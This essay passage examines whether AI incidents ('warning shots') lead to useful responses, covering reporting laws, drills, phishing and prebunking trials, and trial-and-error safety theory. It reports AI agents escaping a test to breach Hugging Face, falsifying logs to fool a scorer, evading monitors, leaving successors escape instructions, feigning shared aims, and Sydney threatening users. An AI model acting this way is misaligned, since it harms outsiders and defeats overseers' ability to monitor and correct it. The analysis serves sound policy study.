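| Deadline | "Without undue delay" for the models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
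| First recipient | The EU's AI Office for the models; national authorities for high-risk systems | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

These laws mainly cover severe harm. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary EU code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. However, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that drove the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only, so it is unclear how far the European reporting duty applied.

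California's definition covers catastrophic harm, and it covers stolen model weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. None of that happened at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that falsified their logs to fool a scoring system met that description.

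The Philadelphia tip would almost certainly fall outside all three laws. It injured nobody, and the California and New York laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which a small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 probably doesn't reach. Legislators had good reason to set a high threshold, since an agency that received every chatbot error could not investigate them all. But as a result, developers may keep private the incidents that others could learn from with the least harm.

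Even when a developer must report an incident, its competitors may learn little. California exempts the reports from its public records law, partly to protect trade secrets and security. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the names. A rival developer might learn from it that three models evaded monitoring, but not which monitor failed or how. Aviation's published crash reports give other airlines far more detail.

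The most useful incident accounts of 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI published 37 pages on the breach, METR and Redwood published 91, and Hugging Face's technical account included code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI could have disclosed much less, although staying silent would have been hard once Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Public databases built on news coverage cannot make up for companies that stay silent. The AI Incident Database could not have recorded the false murder tip in July, August or September. Only Anthropic could have discovered the incident, since even the police did not know an AI system had sent the tip.

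## Whether warning shots lead to useful responses

A warning shot makes a society safer only if the incident happens while there is still time to act, people recognise it as a warning, they trace it to the right cause, and their response fits that cause and lasts. Even if each of these steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all four would succeed only 24% of the time.

### Whether a warning comes in time

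In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would probably kill everyone. They don't expect it to give a warning first. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so an AI disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

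People could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to create a devastating bioweapon. AI companies then argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent system would have recognised the trick. Both arguments lead to more capable AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

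They contrast AI with Apollo 1. On 27 January 1967, a cabin fire killed the spacecraft's three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers concluded that the fire probably started at a wire near a leak-prone cooling line, after the door had worn away the wire's insulation. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. The crew had to release the cabin pressure before opening the hatch, but the controls for doing so were behind the fire. NASA understood every part well enough to change the design, and 15 of the next 16 missions succeeded.

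Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which users became psychotic or killed themselves.

The contrast is fair for the inside of a model, but organisations can learn a good deal without understanding what happens there. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI could not identify a faulty part in the model, as an investigator might identify a worn wire. But it found that it had not run its monitors on the tests in question, and it could correct that without understanding the model better. Even a clear diagnosis is not always enough, since NASA's engineers knew which seal was failing years before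 the Challenger disaster.

Weaker AI systems might give several warnings even if a superintelligence would give none, and the way developers now build AI makes this more likely. Developers replace models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might act before retraining could change those aims, even if it would probably fail. AI systems are also much better at some things than at others, so one might be good enough at hacking to escape but too poor at planning to stay hidden. A model would have less reason to act early, though, if it expected its successors to share its aims.

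### Recognising a warning

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Many people found this funny, because the chatbot could do neither. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, treated the threats as bugs that were easy to patch.

In 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen looked back on the episode in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* and wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person can conclude that disaster was close and another that the danger was exaggerated. People still draw both conclusions from the Cold War's nuclear false alarms, and the research on near misses suggests that people reach the reassuring one more easily. Branwen adds that people who say they will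 worry about AI after a warning shot are arguing in a circle, because they will count an event as a warning only if it convinces them.

He also describes how transcripts of the threats spread across the web, whose text developers use to train new models. By 2024, people could get Meta's Llama 3.1 model to produce a Sydney-like character. Publicity about an incident may therefore help later models imitate it.

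Branwen goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) called the incident a warning shot in a headline. Theo Bearman, a policy researcher, told Common Dreams that it was a "quintessential warning shot". Nobody could dismiss the agents as harmless, as people had dismissed Sydney, because the agents had got into another company's servers.

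But recognition came only after outsiders were harmed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, questions why anyone was surprised. It cites a letter from state attorneys general listing earlier "red flags" inside OpenAI, including an agent that had left its future versions instructions on how to escape.

One way out of Branwen's circle is to write down in advance which observation would call for action. Before the breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he would support much stronger regulation if there were better evidence of an imminent and specific danger. People could still argue about whether a particular event met that standard. A politician who had promised to act if an AI agent broke into another company without being told to would have known in July that the condition was met.

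A loosely worded expectation of what would count as a warning shot is not enough to produce a useful response. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree that evidence of a model only pretending to share its developers' aims would be a reason to stop everything. When an experiment by Anthropic produced something like this, experts argued over whether it was what they had meant, and public attention moved on.

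### Tracing an incident to the right cause

Elmore illustrates the problem of diagnosis with an imaginary disaster in which AI systems running intensive-care machines kill several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has made up its mind or lost interest, and the next such event seems less shocking.

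People who know that AI was involved in an incident can still disagree about which part of the story matters. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations. A hacker from China allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell it. One reader may blame Chinese models that anyone can download, another Anthropic, and a third the banks' security.

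The breach of Hugging Face led to several proposed remedies, some of them poorly suited to it. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before public release. The model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal model still being tested, so a check before public release would have come too late. Warner nevertheless presented the incident as support for stronger rules.

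According to a news report on Rep. Lieu's official website, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill comes closer to addressing what went wrong. But a power to switch off a system is useless until someone notices what the system is doing, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

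Nvidia drew a different lesson and launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open AI tools for security. Platformer traces the alliance to frustration that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself. According to Platformer, it had been unable to do so with leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose cybersecurity abilities the US government had required the companies to limit. Better tools for defenders would help the next victim, but they would not stop a developer's agents from escaping a test. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort for open models.

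### COVID-19 and research on dangerous pathogens

People who doubt that warning shots work often cite the COVID-19 pandemic. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, gave it as an example of a warning that governments had responded to inadequately. His main case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus or other microbe so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this to predict how diseases might evolve and to design vaccines.

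Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists carry out. In August 2025 they wrote that such research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the issue might be harder to address because it had become more political.

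In the United States, that judgement is out of date. The government widened its special reviews of risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the new rules to the pandemic and to concerns about US-funded work in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy. The White House missed the deadline for it, and by September critics of the research told Reason (2025) that they feared nothing meaningful would follow. On 28 July 2026 the White House released a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.

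The ban covers work that could seriously harm society and is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes listed in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). These include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. Scientists and their institutions must attest that a project falls outside the ban, and one independent board will review doubtful cases for all federal agencies.

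A response did come, more than six years after the virus appeared, but it is less clear whether that response fits the danger. It applies only to federally supported research, so laboratories abroad that don't depend on US money can continue. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will consider how to manage privately funded work.

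The restrictions may also catch the wrong research. About half of 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy could weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that in practice the policy could be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive".

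The policy goes beyond the disaster that prompted it by also barring funding for mirror life, which means microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such microbes could in theory threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so officials acted on scientists' arguments without waiting for an accident.

The policy may not last. It replaces the 2024 rules, which were barely two years old (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). A later president could replace it just as easily, because Congress did not write it into law. Political conflict may have helped produce the ban, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares feared, but it also gives the other party a reason to undo it.

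The case therefore supports a narrower claim than Soares made in 2022. A warning can lead to a real prohibition, but the prohibition may take years and cover only part of the danger. A six-year delay would matter more with AI, because developers would have replaced their models many times by then.

### Public alarm without new laws

Many Americans were already alarmed about AI in 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

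Congress had not passed a law in response to this concern. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought AI safety legislation was very unlikely before the November elections, although Senator Josh Hawley was planning to investigate OpenAI's part in the breach. According to Curi, AI executives also believed in October that regulation had no chance of passing at the time. Voters who worry about AI can still choose a candidate because of prices or health care, so legislators may not lose votes by waiting.

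The two polls also cannot show that the breach caused the alarm. By September people had also heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which, according to Fortune (2026), had a greater effect than earlier departures such as OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever's in 2024. To separate the effects of the breach and the resignation, pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after each event. If the resignation caused most of the alarm, then a verbal warning can alarm people without anyone suffering an incident.

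### What forecasters expected

Before 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated the effect of a warning shot that year. He gave it an 85% chance of having no major effect, a 12% chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3% chance of making it a lot better.

He used "warning shot" to mean an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly, or at least roughly 300 deaths, which is much larger than the incidents of 2026. He expected a frightened public to make rushed decisions, and thought regulation might slow careful developers more than reckless ones. A disaster might also convince governments that AI was powerful enough to deserve far more investment. He thought fear alone would not give anyone a correct understanding of the problem.

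Bensinger stressed that these were rough personal guesses, and even taken at face value they don't show whether the warning would do net harm. He assumed that without it there was only a 1% chance of things going well, so the 12% of bad cases could lower the overall chance by at most 0.12 percentage points. The warning would help on average if the chance rose from 1% to anything above 5% in the 3% of good cases. Someone who thinks things will probably go well has much more to lose from a bad reaction.

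The Forecasting Research Institute got different answers when it asked about different kinds of warning shots. In one study, experts did not expect a warning shot involving "administrative disempowerment", rather than deaths or property damage, to lower the risk of catastrophe. In another, participants who were already concerned about AI gave a lower risk of catastrophe if "escalating warning shots" killed many people or caused great damage.

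The institute warned against reading much into the first result, because only four to six experts had answered each question. The second result is hard to interpret because escalating disasters would be evidence that AI was becoming dangerous gradually, which is good news compared with a sudden catastrophe, even if nobody responded to them. A lower estimate may therefore reflect this evidence as well as any improvement in policy.

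### Work done before the warning

Elmore argues that a warning's effect depends mostly on what people have learned beforehand, and gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She knew why many linguists had doubted that a machine could learn to converse from text alone, so seeing one do it convinced her that AI would surpass people within her lifetime. Unlike the millions of others who saw the same chatbot, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months.

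In her account, an event works as a warning if it confirms something people had already decided would mean danger, is quick to recognise, and points to a next step. One campaigner's experience is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the NSA's push for new encryption fits her account. The agency could tell network operators to hurry because standards and a timetable already existed.

Having a plan ready can make a large response to a warning shot possible, but the plan may not suit the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

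One reason to prepare is that legislators can decide how to respond before anyone knows whom the next incident will embarrass. They could agree which kinds of event would trigger an investigation or a pause, and draft the necessary powers. They would then be less exposed to panic and to companies' arguments that a particular event does not count. But preparation also raises the risk of false alarms, because people who have spent years waiting for a warning are tempted to see one in ambiguous evidence, and false alarms would make later warnings less credible.

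### Companies' plans for the day after

Curi reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through how the public and politicians might respond to a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her in October that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it runs such exercises to prepare for a range of circumstances and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

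The planning is mainly a race to educate members of Congress. Executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but run into difficulties, because the economy now depends heavily on building data centres and people can already download many capable models that no government could recall.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees this as part of an old pattern. For thirty years, he argues, scenarios have treated a digital catastrophe as inevitable and assumed that only its aftermath, or fear of it, would move Washington to act. Journalists then report the scenarios as if they were evidence of the threat. Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and to a planning method that RAND named after it. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran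 launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its own neighbours. Lawson observes that in the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

Lawson accepts that planning is worthwhile, but objects that these exercises also market a company's preferred policies to Congress. He is right that executives' expectations are not independent evidence, because executives have an interest in how Congress responds. But failed predictions about cyberwar in the 1990s are weak evidence about AI agents, which had already broken into several companies by the time he wrote.

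A more hopeful example is President Reagan's response to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. He saw it before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped to change his views on nuclear war. If so, the film influenced him without a nuclear war having to happen first.

The companies may well be right about data centres and downloadable models, but their points are also reasons not to restrict the companies. If members of Congress hear only from the companies before a disaster, the only detailed plan available immediately afterwards will be one the companies helped to write.

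## Drills and staged failures as a substitute for real harm

If institutions could learn as much from a staged failure as from a real one, nobody would have to get hurt first. Institutions could also choose the size of the shock. But people may take an exercise less seriously than an emergency, and an exercise can include only the dangers its designers have thought of.

### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineers deliberately cause faults in a working computer system to see whether it keeps running. Netflix popularized the practice in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to fix any problems.

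Suppose a bank uses an AI model to answer customers' messages, and its engineers want to know what would happen if the model went down. They could find out in five steps:

1. They describe normal behaviour with a number. The bank usually answers 95% of messages within five minutes, and they expect it to stay above 90% without the model, because messages should pass to human staff.
2. They inject a bounded fault by cutting off the model for 1% of customers.
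3. They observe those customers and compare them with the other 99%.
4. They stop after 15 minutes, or earlier if the share answered in time drops below 80%.
5. They repair what went wrong and repeat the experiment. The messages might, for example, have gone to an inbox that nobody had opened since the bank introduced the model.

When a fault is staged for only some customers, the others show what would have happened without it. Repeating the fault after the repair shows whether the repair worked. Both are hard to establish after a real incident.

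The bound limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If the bank receives 10,000 messages in those 15 minutes, the fault affects about 100 of them. The stop matters because a fault can spread or do more harm than the engineers expected, but it only helps with harm that ends when the fault does. Reconnecting the model ends a delay but cannot recover customer records that an AI agent has sent to a stranger. Engineers should stage that failure on a copy of the system, with invented records.

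Keeping the experiment small also limits what the engineers can learn. Staff who easily handle 100 extra messages might be overwhelmed by 10,000. The small experiment shows that messages reach the staff, but not that the bank employs enough staff for a larger surge.

OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 was also a staged exercise, but the limit meant to contain it failed, and staff did not stop it after an early alert.

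### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff simulated ones, and anyone who clicks sees a page about how to spot the next one. If a small, harmless failure followed immediately by a lesson makes people stronger, these drills should make staff better at spotting phishing.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month. Employees who clicked saw only an error message if they were in the control group, and a lesson if they were in one of the other four groups. The lesson was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email they had clicked on.

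On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

A reduction of this size does little to stop an attacker, who may need only one click. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, that figure falls only to 82%.

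The effect was small partly because people ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had started one without finishing. The lesson may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues found no such reduction among those who finished the fixed page.

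Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect from training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The title is stronger than the evidence, because the firm required nearly everyone to take the training, which left only 462 people in the control group. If about 10% of that group clicked, chance could have moved its click rate by almost three percentage points in either direction, enough to hide a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

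Exposure to staged failures may even do harm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicked saw a short lesson. Of those who clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that failing without consequences emboldens people, much as a lucky escape does, but they could not separate the effect of failing from that of the lesson. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase.

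*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, reported a more favourable result. Employees who failed a test and then completed follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. The training may explain some of this improvement, but even without training, a person who clicks on one fake email in ten at random will pass the next test nine times out of ten. Measuring the training's effect would require a comparison with similar people who failed and received no training.

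The benefit may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller trial in which trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again.

Fake emails may be more useful for testing the organisation than for training individuals. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the cases they compared, someone reported a fake email before a colleague clicked on it. A security team that quickly deletes a reported email from every inbox could protect people who would have fallen for it. The team can practise and time that response whether or not other employees learn anything.

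### Practice against manipulation

Prebunking, which psychologists also call inoculation, exposes people to a weakened form of misinformation, or to the techniques behind it, so that they can resist the real thing later. A summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which prebunking made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people became better at recognising emotional manipulation, but became better at judging what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

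The effects fade within weeks. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a warning about false claims that scientists disagree over climate change. Its protective effect had shrunk by about half after eight days and by about 60% after 29. In another, participants played a game in which they spread misinformation themselves. The game's effect was large at first but no longer statistically significant after nine days. The evidence on videos is less clear. In one experiment, a short video kept 78% of its effect after 29 days, but according to the paper's discussion, the effect of videos stops being statistically significant within two weeks.

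How much people remembered best predicted how long the protection lasted. A second video that repeated how the manipulation works kept the effect at full strength for the month, while one that only repeated the warning added little. Institutions that rely on such training would therefore have to keep repeating its content, as they do with fire drills.

Recent tests with AI-made content have had mixed results. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught American adults the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, such as appeals to fear and hints of a conspiracy. The 749 participants rated true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the average gap between the two ratings by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. For claims participants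 found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points, which was significant. New falsehoods are often unfamiliar, so the briefing could be useful against them, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasted.

People may not need to practise. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have such instructions and may present information selectively. Those who read it changed their views about half as much as those who didn't. The researchers measured the effect only straight after the conversation, so they don't know how long the protection lasts.

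Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a more elaborate lesson in which people played the part of a language model in training. Among 274 participants, the lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by an AI agent by 42%, again within a single session. The agents asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no good reason or promoted a particular hotel. Persuasion fell somewhat in all three cases, including the charity, so some participants may have become harder to persuade in general. However, those who did pay gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no good cause, which suggests that they distinguished between the two to some extent.

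### Stronger models and stronger societies

Jin and Lee want staged stress to be a permanent part of AI safety. They object to testing an AI system only once before release, because attackers change their methods and a system that nobody challenges can become worse at handling surprises. They propose challenging it repeatedly within safety limits, so that each test widens the range of situations it can handle. When a test can only be run on a live system, they ask for users' consent and a fallback.

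Their definition of antifragility concerns the gap between the best available plan and the plan a system actually chooses:

Δ(t) = V(best plan) − V(chosen plan)

Here V is how well a plan works in the real world, and t is the number of times developers have updated their picture of that world. The gap is large if the picture leaves out a possible disaster, because a plan that looks excellent may then lead to that disaster. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap falls over successive updates, and fragile if the average gap rises.

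More testing does not help if every test is based on the same incomplete understanding of what can go wrong. A developer might try a hospital scheduling system on a million simulated staff shortages without discovering that false patient records can mislead it, because none of the tests included false records. Jin and Lee therefore want outside testers and a public catalogue of discovered weaknesses.

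The definition has weaknesses. If the gap is 1,000 at first and zero afterwards, the average falls from 1,000 to 500 to 333 and so on, so the system counts as antifragile even though the first failure might have destroyed it. Jin and Lee's formula doesn't rule this out, though their safety limits guard against it. A system that improves steadily without ever meeting a shock also qualifies, so a falling gap doesn't show that stress caused the improvement. Since nobody knows the best plan for the real world, Jin and Lee allow developers to compare the system with the best picture of the world anyone can build. A disaster missing from both that picture and the system's own would not show up in the gap.

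A real improvement in a model does not necessarily make society stronger. When Guo and colleagues gave the same briefing to a language model playing American adults, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims rose from 0.77 to 2.06 points. This 1.29-point gain is more than five times the uncertain gain among real people. A platform could use such a model to screen posts, but its users would be no better at judging the posts the model missed, and they may depend on the model more as it becomes more reliable.

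A system can also have the potential to learn without improving. De la Chica and colleagues claim only to detect that potential. None of their five arrangements of AI agents had a way to learn from repeated exposure, and the one whose answers deteriorated most also scored highest for potential. A fire drill in which nobody can find the exit reveals a lot to improve, but the building becomes safer only if someone fixes the problem, for example by putting up signs.

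### Exercises for AI emergencies

Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies, mostly in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held its first one with AI companies in June 2024. CISA did not disclose the scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two such exercises.

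Later exercises had participants play national leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis.

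In July 2026 members of Congress took part in a war game about Taiwan that included AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the G7 countries also plan exercises on AI risks to finance, but in October they had not set a date. AI companies rehearse catastrophes privately, partly to prepare for the political reaction.

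*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Participants had to act on ambiguous intelligence while signs of foreign interference emerged. As the breach of Hugging Face showed, this is more realistic than telling participants the cause at the start.

A report on such an exercise can record what participants did, but not whether they would now do better in a real crisis. Researchers could check this by giving the exercise to some agencies and not others, then testing both groups on a different scenario six months later. The history of phishing training shows why such tests matter, since employers bought it for years before large controlled trials cast doubt on it. Each session has only 15 to 20 officials, so a comparable trial would need many sessions.

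Some benefits of drills are easier to check than others. Suppose a drill reveals that none of the participants know who can order a company to shut down a model. A year later, anyone can ask whether the government has assigned that power and whether the officials on duty know who holds it.

### What real events add

Whoever writes a tabletop exercise decides what caused the crisis, so participants cannot discover a cause the writer never imagined. Few writers would have invented what OpenAI's agents did before and during the breach of Hugging Face.

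Yet discovering such behaviour doesn't require harm to outsiders. The agents were taking a test, and OpenAI's staff had seen early signs weeks before the breach. If the boundary had been secure and the team had followed up on those signs, OpenAI could have learned most of this without anyone breaking into Hugging Face. Experiments on real systems can therefore safely reveal unknown causes that a scripted exercise cannot, provided the boundary holds.

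Drills can reveal weaknesses more easily than they can create the political will to fix them. OpenAI already had suitable monitors but required them on its riskiest tests only after the breach. A film such as *The Day After* can sometimes influence a leader, but a private exercise reaches few of the voters and executives whose support a costly change would need.

Real events also test whether people will accept the disruption caused by shutting a system down. An official can order an AI service offline in an exercise without disrupting anything, but in a real emergency the same order might halt hospital admissions and card payments across a country, based on evidence that could turn out to be wrong.

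## The argument for accepting small AI harms

Drills and tests cannot reveal every danger of a technology before people use it. Some writers conclude that society should let people use it early, accept the small harms that follow and learn from them how to avoid large ones. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for this view, decades before modern AI.

### Wildavsky on trial and error

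Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of American Scientist, he argued that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of any machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find the faults, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

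He expanded the letter's argument in a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear, and learning from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, gives his examples from medicine. A rule that bars a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience.

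In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation requires a regulator to know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience instead requires general resources, such as money, knowledge and organisation, which people can use against whatever danger turns up. Aaron Wildavsky's book compares the 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles with a slightly smaller one in Managua a year later, which killed far more people. A rich city can afford stronger buildings and more hospitals even if nobody knows when an earthquake will come.

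Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", by which a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. Taleb later made much the same argument about restaurants. In the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) stresses that the parts must fail independently of one another, a condition that also applies to the restaurants.

Wildavsky accepted other limits too. He preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In the 1979 letter he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with varied energy sources can cope when one fails. By the same reasoning, he might have worried about an economy that runs on a handful of AI models.

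Wildavsky's historical evidence is weaker than his logic. He argued that society keeps getting safer even as it adopts new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered. He adds that public health improved partly because governments monitored it more actively than Wildavsky would have liked. That improvement could therefore be evidence for anticipation.

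### From nuclear power to AI

The policy analyst Adam Thierer applies the argument to AI. He says that *Searching for Safety* inspired his book *Permissionless Innovation*, whose title means that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking a regulator first. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that rules written in advance forbid things that would have done no harm and miss harms that nobody foresaw. He would rely mainly on remedies that apply after something goes wrong, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

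Thierer makes an exception for some harms, such as irreversible or catastrophic ones. He accepts strict precautions against these, and he includes autonomous weapons among them. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he adds that pervasive automated policing with facial recognition may also need such precautions.

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment applies trial and error to a series of increasingly powerful systems. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that releasing weaker systems first would mean fewer situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right", and would give them time to adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans, to arrive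 at a single moment. It now expects a series of ever more useful systems, and hopes to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, goes further in the company's 2026 principles, calling society-wide resilience an "expansion" of iterative deployment. One of his examples is a defence that works against any new pathogen. He adds that the company does not intend this to be its only safety strategy.

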